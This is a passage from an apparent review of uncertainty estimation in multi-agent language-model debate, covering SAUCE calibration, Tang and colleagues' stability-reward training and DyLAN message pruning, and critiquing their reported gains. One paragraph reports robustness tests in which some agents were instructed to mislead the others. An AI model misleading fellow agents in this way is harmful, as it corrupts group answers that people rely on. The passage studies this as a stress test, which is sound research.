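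These figures measure only ranking, and none of the raw scores is a calibrated probability. Zhang and colleagues convert SAUCE scores to probabilities by fitting a curve to questions with known answers. In the Qwen3-4B debates on MMLU-Pro, the resulting Brier score (lower is better) was 0.192 for SAUCE, 0.200 for average vote share and 0.213 for final vote share, so SAUCE was best, again by a small margin.

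If a developer already has a set of labelled questions, a trained calibrator such as CAGE-CAL can use more of the record. It would need new labels whenever the models or the kind of question change a lot.

### Training agents to be stable

An estimator can only use evidence from the conversation, so some researchers have tried to change how the agents behave. Tang and colleagues turn their three uncertainty scores into a training reward. The reward is higher when agents keep their answers, agree with one another and end with a clear majority, and when the group's final answer is correct. For agents that were less stable before training, the reward gives more weight to stability and less to correctness.

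The table shows results for five different models debating for five rounds. MAPPO is an existing reinforcement-learning method that the researchers adapted to reward consensus.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, MAPPO | Accuracy, new method | System-level uncertainty, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 73.6% | 92.3% | 0.285 → 0.058 |
| TruthfulQA | 71.8% | 74.2% | 88.7% | 0.235 → 0.068 |
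| CommonsenseQA | 75.4% | 78.2% | 91.5% | 0.225 → 0.052 |

These are by far the largest gains in accuracy from any change to debate covered here, but there is reason to doubt them. Five copies of Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% on GSM8K before training and 90.2% after. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored about 90% on the same benchmark with no special training. The method may therefore have fixed a problem specific to this set-up, such as answers in the wrong format, rather than a weakness of debate in general.

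The breakdown of the gains by question is also inconsistent with the reported average. Tang and colleagues sorted questions by how uncertain the untrained group was about them. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the least uncertain questions, by 18.3 points on the most uncertain ones, and by amounts in between on the rest. But the average gain in the table is 19 points, and an average can't be higher than the largest gain in any group.

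We also can't tell how much the stability rewards contributed. Removing any one of the three lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 4 to 8 points, which suggests that each helps, but no group was trained only on whether its answers were correct. Training on correct answers improves models whether or not they debate, so it could account for much of the gain.

The trained groups were more accurate than the untrained groups when the researchers instructed some agents to mislead the others. With one misleading agent out of five, accuracy on GSM8K was 79.6% for the trained group and 54.9% for the untrained group. With three, it was 56.2% for the trained group and 9.4% for the untrained group.

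Tang and colleagues describe the trained groups as better calibrated, but they report neither calibration error nor Brier scores. The training rewards lower disagreement, so lower uncertainty scores don't show that the remaining disagreement predicts errors any better. About 8% of the trained group's answers on GSM8K were still wrong. If the agents now agree unanimously on those wrong answers, the training has made the group's mistakes harder to detect, even though it has made the group more accurate.

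The method also requires questions with known answers and models that the developer can retrain. Tang and colleagues used eight A100 processors for ten passes through the training data. Running the trained group takes no more compute than an ordinary debate.

### Letting disagreement survive

A developer can also change which messages the agents read, without any training. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) proposes keeping messages selectively. DyLAN, the second protocol in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, already does this. After each round, it ranks the agents' replies and keeps only the best two, and it stops early once two thirds of the agents agree. With three agents, a debate can therefore end while one of them still disagrees.

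This seems to make the remaining disagreement more informative. Across five models, each tested on three benchmarks, the system-level score from *The Value of Variance* had an average AUROC of 0.61 after ordinary debate and 0.69 with DyLAN. The AUROC was higher with DyLAN in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The averages are calculated here from Zhang and colleagues' results. The experiment wasn't designed to explain the difference, which could come from the ranking, the early stop or both. The AUROC measures how well disagreement reveals errors, not whether the groups were right more often. Ranking the replies requires extra work, though stopping early saves some.

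*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) delays convergence, which is nearly the opposite of Tang and colleagues' training, where groups are rewarded more for agreeing early. A delay gives agents time to find different solutions or check their own, but extra rounds alone don't create independent evidence.

Preserving disagreement is useful only if it remains more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose the only sign of a wrong answer is a split final vote. If half of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones have split votes, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers is 0.70. If a new protocol raises those shares to 80% and 70%, the AUROC falls to 0.55. A person who reviews every split vote would catch more errors under the new protocol, but would also read seven times as many right answers.

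Adaptive debate and confidence-weighted debate can avoid some of this trade-off, but only if the agents' confidence scores are informative before they start talking.
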